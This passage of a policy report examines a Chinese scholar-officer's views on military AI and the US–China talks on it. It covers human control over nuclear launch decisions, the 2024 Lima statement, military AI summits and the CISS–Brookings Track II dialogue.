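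A narrower version of the forecast is more plausible. An uncrewed jet that flies beside a crewed fighter and reacts to the enemy by itself is expensive and difficult to build, and the United States and China are well placed to lead in it. China also makes many of the motors, batteries and cameras in other countries' drones, so it can profit from the spread of drones without selling the finished weapon. Even this version assumes that China keeps up in AI despite American limits on chips, an assumption Zhou didn't discuss.

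He also did not address the part of the question about civilisation. On the podcast he linked AI weapons only to sales, although in 2024 he had linked them to human control. Slezkine ended the interview by saying he hoped robots would do all the fighting and people all the living, and Zhou thanked him.

### Who should write the rules

Zhou's next recorded remark on AI came at a lecture at Tsinghua on 30 June 2026, which Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave to nearly 100 students and staff. Zhou said that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe to act, according to a one-sentence paraphrase in Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* in the South China Morning Post. CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) mentions Zhou only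 as the person who presented Geiss with a plaque.

Geiss described autonomous weapons and a much faster pace of battle, and warned that AI was adding instability when the great powers already talked too little about nuclear weapons. He conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. But he thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that people must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should have no role in nuclear command and control. That last principle matches the stricter of the two limits Zhou conflated in 2024.

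Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds. Scientists would define a capability they considered too dangerous, and governments would agree not to develop or field it for now. Yang doesn't report an example from Geiss, but one might be a swarm of drones that can choose new targets after losing contact with its operators. Governments could act before the weapon exists, when no military has yet spent money on it, which would address the worry Zhou borrowed from John Allen in 2021. But software can cross a threshold in a laboratory without anyone outside noticing, and a government that suspected its rival of doing so would be tempted to go ahead too.

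Geiss wished that the United States and China would take up the moratorium between them, so he and Zhou agreed about who needs to talk, but they differed over the role of other countries and industry. CISS reports that Geiss urged countries to uphold multilateralism, involve industry, and maintain human control throughout an AI system's life. In his sentence, Zhou gives the two governments the leading role and doesn't say what rules they should write.

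There is a good case for starting with an agreement on military AI between the United States and China. Rules that the strongest military powers ignore won't restrain the most capable weapons. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at one summit on military AI signed a joint declaration, but China and the United States did not. Some of the worst dangers also arise between these two governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario that American and Chinese experts presented in September 2026, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it. A direct line and an agreed procedure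 between the two capitals might help in those minutes, while a treaty among a hundred states would be of little use.

Zhou's colleague Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, makes a related argument in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). She writes that the United States and China have "a special responsibility" because they lead in developing and spreading AI, but that their rivalry hinders real dialogue. If others wait for the two to lead and they can't agree, there will be no rules. The unsigned declaration also supports this objection, since both governments passed up a chance to lead.

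Two powers might also write rules that suit themselves, such as by restricting the cheap drones that smaller armies depend on while leaving their own advanced aircraft alone. Zhou's forecast about arms sales makes this worry more serious, because if he is right, the countries writing the rules will also be the main sellers of the weapons. They could use that position well by refusing to sell to buyers who won't accept limits on use, but they would lose business. If he is wrong, and Turkey, Iran and others keep selling, an agreement between Beijing and Washington won't cover many of the drones that armies use.

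Zhou's impatience with Europe is partly fair. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, so the EU has no binding law on military AI for others to adopt. But people around him have taken Europe more seriously. CISS has reported a discussion in which one speaker described the European approach as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons with graded controls on semi-autonomous ones. The speaker also called for a binding treaty and for the United States, China and the EU to work on standards together. CISS held four dialogues with European experts on AI and security in 2024 and 2025, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zhou's remark is consistent with his earlier dismissal of Europe as an AI power on the podcast, but a country that is behind in AI can still propose a good rule.

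The day after the lecture, CISS and UNIDIR held a seminar on military AI at Tsinghua, with scholars from several universities and the PLA's Academy of Military Science. CISS (2026) records that Zhou chaired the session on managing risks, where participants discussed whether confidence-building measures for military AI were feasible, but it attributes no opinion to him.

He was in the news again when the Xiangshan Forum met that September. *Xiangshan Forum* (2026), a video by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, includes delegates' concerns about unchecked AI and an interview with him, which CNA describes as being about relations between the United States and China.

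## How his proposals compare with US–China talks on military AI

Zhou wants people to control nuclear weapons, the Chinese and American militaries to discuss AI, and the two countries to lead in writing the rules. By December 2026 the two governments had promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had opened a dialogue on AI within their trade talks. According to the American side, their presidents had also reached a loose understanding about AI in other military decisions.

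### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Xi and Biden agreed to hold them. Diplomats and White House officials led the delegations. Sun (2026), a fellow at CISS, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that they discussed the technology's risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". He thinks the meeting made AI a "standing item" in government talks. That is generous, since more than two years then passed without another official meeting on AI, as his colleague Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

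Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two sides have since met at least once. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was on a state visit to Washington at the time. By the end of the visit, the two governments had formally established the dialogue, scheduled the "next exchange" for November and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

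It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but the exchange was meant to be between experts.

Military AI isn't on the dialogue's published agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents. The newspaper also reported that he wanted to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which could include weapons but doesn't mention them. In 2024 Zhou pointed out that Xi and Biden had not said whether their militaries would join the AI talks. Two years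 later, this is still unclear from the published plans for the new dialogue.

The presidents apparently discussed military AI themselves. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account, and Beijing may describe the understanding differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could be read to include or exclude military AI.

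Bessent also described the understanding inconsistently, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first version but probably not the second. "Involved" is a weak word, because it covers an officer who switches on a system and walks away. In 2024 Zhou used the stronger phrase "absolute human control", but only about nuclear command. A week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

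The Shenzhen meeting also suggests that talks on military AI can continue despite a dispute over technology. In August, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met, but by Bessent's account they still reached their understanding. Such disputes may more easily disrupt detailed work between experts.

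### What the 2024 nuclear statement leaves open

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement followed what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy". They also said that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase China had used in a 2021 position paper.

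Seven months before Lima, Zhou said that AI and nuclear weapons would be difficult to discuss in the near future. He underestimated how soon the leaders could agree on a one-sentence promise, but he was right that detailed talks would be difficult. In May 2026, CNAS was still urging the two governments to have experts work out what the promise means in practice.

The statement covers only one step in nuclear command and control, the leader's decision. When satellites and radars detect a possible launch, software may sort the signals and estimate how likely an attack is. Officers judge the warning, and staff prepare options, perhaps with software that ranks them. A leader then decides, and a communications system carries the order to the missile crews. The software might put the chance of an attack at 95 per cent, recommend one of three responses and show that eight minutes remain. A leader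 who accepts the recommendation has still made the decision, so the government has kept its promise.

Sun raises this problem in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the 2025 paper he wrote with Xiao and two Americans. He argues that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person's role is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants governments to be able to show that the control is real.

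The statement also does not specify when a person must decide. A government could program a system in advance to launch if it loses contact with the capital. Software would then carry out a decision that people had made, perhaps years earlier, so the government could argue that the system was consistent with the Lima wording.

The statement also doesn't cover conventional strikes. Some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and Sun thinks it is often technically impossible to tell which mission a system is on. Software that chose targets for a conventional attack could therefore select launchers that also carry nuclear warheads. The other side might conclude that the attacker was trying to disarm it, even though the attacker had used no nuclear weapon.

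In the same paper, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, proposes that both countries also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Zhou made a similar proposal for cyberspace in 2021. Such a pledge would deal with an attack from outside, but not with a government's reliance on its own faulty software.

Experts summarise the statement differently. Sun describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which could apply to everything from storage to launch. CNAS describes it as a promise that humans will make the final decision, which is closer to the text.

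Sun does not think the promise should be expanded into a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, which he calls "unrealistic", and he thinks both sides should consider AI's benefits. He would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step and look for limits that both countries can accept. This is less demanding than Zhou's call for absolute oversight of any application.

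It could also help with Zhou's own objection that each side would first have to describe its nuclear command system to the other. The two governments could discuss a generic system, without revealing how their own systems work, and agree, for example, that no software may send a launch order by itself. They still could not check each other's compliance, but Zhou doesn't require such checks for a no-first-use pledge either.

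### Whether the Chinese military wants to talk

Zhou presents dialogue between the two militaries as in both countries' interest. But the Chinese military twice refused when the Pentagon tried to put AI on the agenda of their talks, according to a 2022 article by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen is a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

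Allen worked for the side making the request, and his account can't establish why the PLA refused. But it fits Zhou's account of the maritime talks. Chinese officers may have suspected that discussing AI safety, like discussing safe distances at sea, would make American operations near China look normal. The PLA may also have thought it was too far behind for what Zhou calls "strategic equilibrium". CNAS still describes the PLA's ambitions in AI as "clear but untested", while American forces have used AI in Venezuela and Iran.

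Beijing has been more willing to discuss AI in general. CNAS reports that China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, though the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. But according to Xiao, as of late August 2026 Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. Her own list focused on misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunctions of advanced models, and social effects such as job losses. She warned that a false alarm or an unintended cyber operation could lead to a military crisis, but her remedy was emergency contact points between government agencies.

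Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Zhou expects military talks only "in the long term", which is compatible with this advice, though he has not endorsed it.

The strongest argument for talks is that AI could cause accidents that neither military has rules for. CNAS asks what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's. Sceptics reply that Beijing broke a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity and that any new agreement would constrain the United States more than China. CNAS accepts that China's record calls for vigilance, but argues that the Pentagon already has a policy on military AI, so US diplomats would mostly be asking China to accept limits that the United States already observes. That argument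 is persuasive as long as Washington keeps the policy.

In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Zhou spent his career on this kind of agreement, and it probably matters more to his approach than the AI dialogue does. But it would also leave the governments with one channel for AI incidents and another for military crises. If two drone ships collided, an officer would need to know which channel to use, and might well not know at first whether software or a person had caused the collision. The two channels would therefore have to be connected. EconoTimes reported in November that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

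### Summits, declarations and the UN

Zhou wants China and the United States to lead the rule-making, but other countries have done much of it so far. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. China endorsed a short call to action at the first, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, supported a longer "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also declined to sign. China has also stayed out of a separate American framework on the military use of AI, launched in 2023, which 54 other countries support, according to CNAS.

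The Seoul document called for human control over actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as those that carry it out. China declined to endorse it in September 2024 and agreed to the narrower Lima statement two months later. The nuclear wording may not have been the reason China declined, because the document covered many other subjects. But China has so far accepted human control only over the decision itself, and not the harder part of what Zhou asked for in 2025, which is human control over the software that leads up to it.

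China's public objections to such declarations are mostly about who makes the rules. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部:各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). She was not discussing the military summits, and her objection applies less to them because their organisers invited China and it attended. In its 2021 position paper, Beijing also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military advantage" and favoured the United Nations as the place to negotiate.

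That preference is awkward for Zhou, because if all countries should write the rules together, China and the United States shouldn't write them first and present the result to everyone else. Sun insists that cooperation between the two is not meant to create a "G2". He suggests that the two countries encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. Zhou has proposed a similar route for no first use, so he could probably accept this one for AI, but his recorded remark about rule-making is much blunter.

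Chinese officials regularly endorse human control in broad terms. The defence ministry called for human primacy in military AI in March 2026. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", as Xiao quotes him. His speech was about AI in general, and neither statement defines how much control is enough.

China has been more precise in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and its positions there show that it was prepared to prohibit little. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it said that an unacceptable weapon would have five features: it would be lethal, operate without any human intervention for its whole mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

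A weapon apparently needs all five features to count as unacceptable. An attack drone that flies into an area, chooses a vehicle and destroys it can kill without anyone approving the target, but it falls outside the definition if its operator can recall it. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would barely restrict them. When the UN General Assembly voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, China abstained.

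Zhou said in 2024 that both countries understand the importance of human control. This is true in principle, but the Chinese definition shows how a government can support the principle and still keep nearly every weapon it might want to build. Zhou's recorded remarks don't show whether he would ask for more than his government does.

### The CISS–Brookings dialogue

Experts from the two countries have discussed military AI for longer than their governments have. CISS and Brookings began their Track II dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each institution has published project reports and three reports on AI terminology.

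The glossaries address an ambiguity in translation. The English text of Xiao's August essay refers to "AI safety and security", while the Chinese translation uses *anquan* for both. Zhou had found the same ambiguity in the maritime talks, where it helped keep the two sides from agreeing. A shared glossary can't give the governments the same goals, but it can help them recognize sooner that their goals differ.

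In the 2025 paper, members of both delegations discuss which dangers the two governments should tackle first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. It starts with a trigger, such as a software fault or a government's deliberate use of AI. A military system then acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds, possibly with AI systems of its own that make matters worse.

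Sisson offers three ways to rank the possible causes. Governments could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which each type of system could cause one, or start with the technologies closest to use. These methods can produce different rankings. Small attack drones are already in service and could go wrong in many situations, so the second and third methods would probably put them near the top. A false nuclear warning is presumably much less likely but could kill millions, so the first method might rank it higher. That depends on a probability nobody knows how to estimate. Sisson admits she has no basis for trusting one method over the others.

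Sun prefers to start with technologies near deployment while monitoring the rest, because an immature system can suddenly become usable. Kahl is more concerned that neither side could verify an agreement. Software for cyberattacks may be on civilian or military networks, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to verify compliance could expose military secrets.

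Kahl therefore suggests measures that don't depend on inspecting software. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, agree how to communicate when an AI system causes unintended harm, and promise not to fake official messages with AI. He also proposes requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one side intercepts the other's aircraft or shadows its ships. This last proposal comes close to extending to autonomous craft the rules Zhou has promoted since 2014. It is also more useful than a general norm because a captain would know what to expect from the other side, although its software could still malfunction.

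There is no firm evidence that Zhou took part in the CISS–Brookings dialogue. He was not one of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper. Nor did he co-write the June 2026 report, which was written by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Qi Haotian and Dong Ting, with Qi writing the chapter on military applications. He could still have taken part, because more than 40 people attended the February 2026 round and most of them wrote neither publication. Sun thinks retired officers are useful in such talks, and Zhou would be an obvious person for CISS to invite. But Zhou's 2021 reference to John Allen's views shows only that he followed the discussion.

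His part in nuclear talks is also uncertain. In his 2024 essay he reported what Chinese delegates had told Americans at semi-official talks in Shanghai that March, but he could have learned this from colleagues or the press. The best-documented expert meeting on military AI that Zhou took part in is the CISS–UNIDIR seminar of July 2026. It brought together Chinese scholars and a UN institute, so it doesn't count as US–China Track II.
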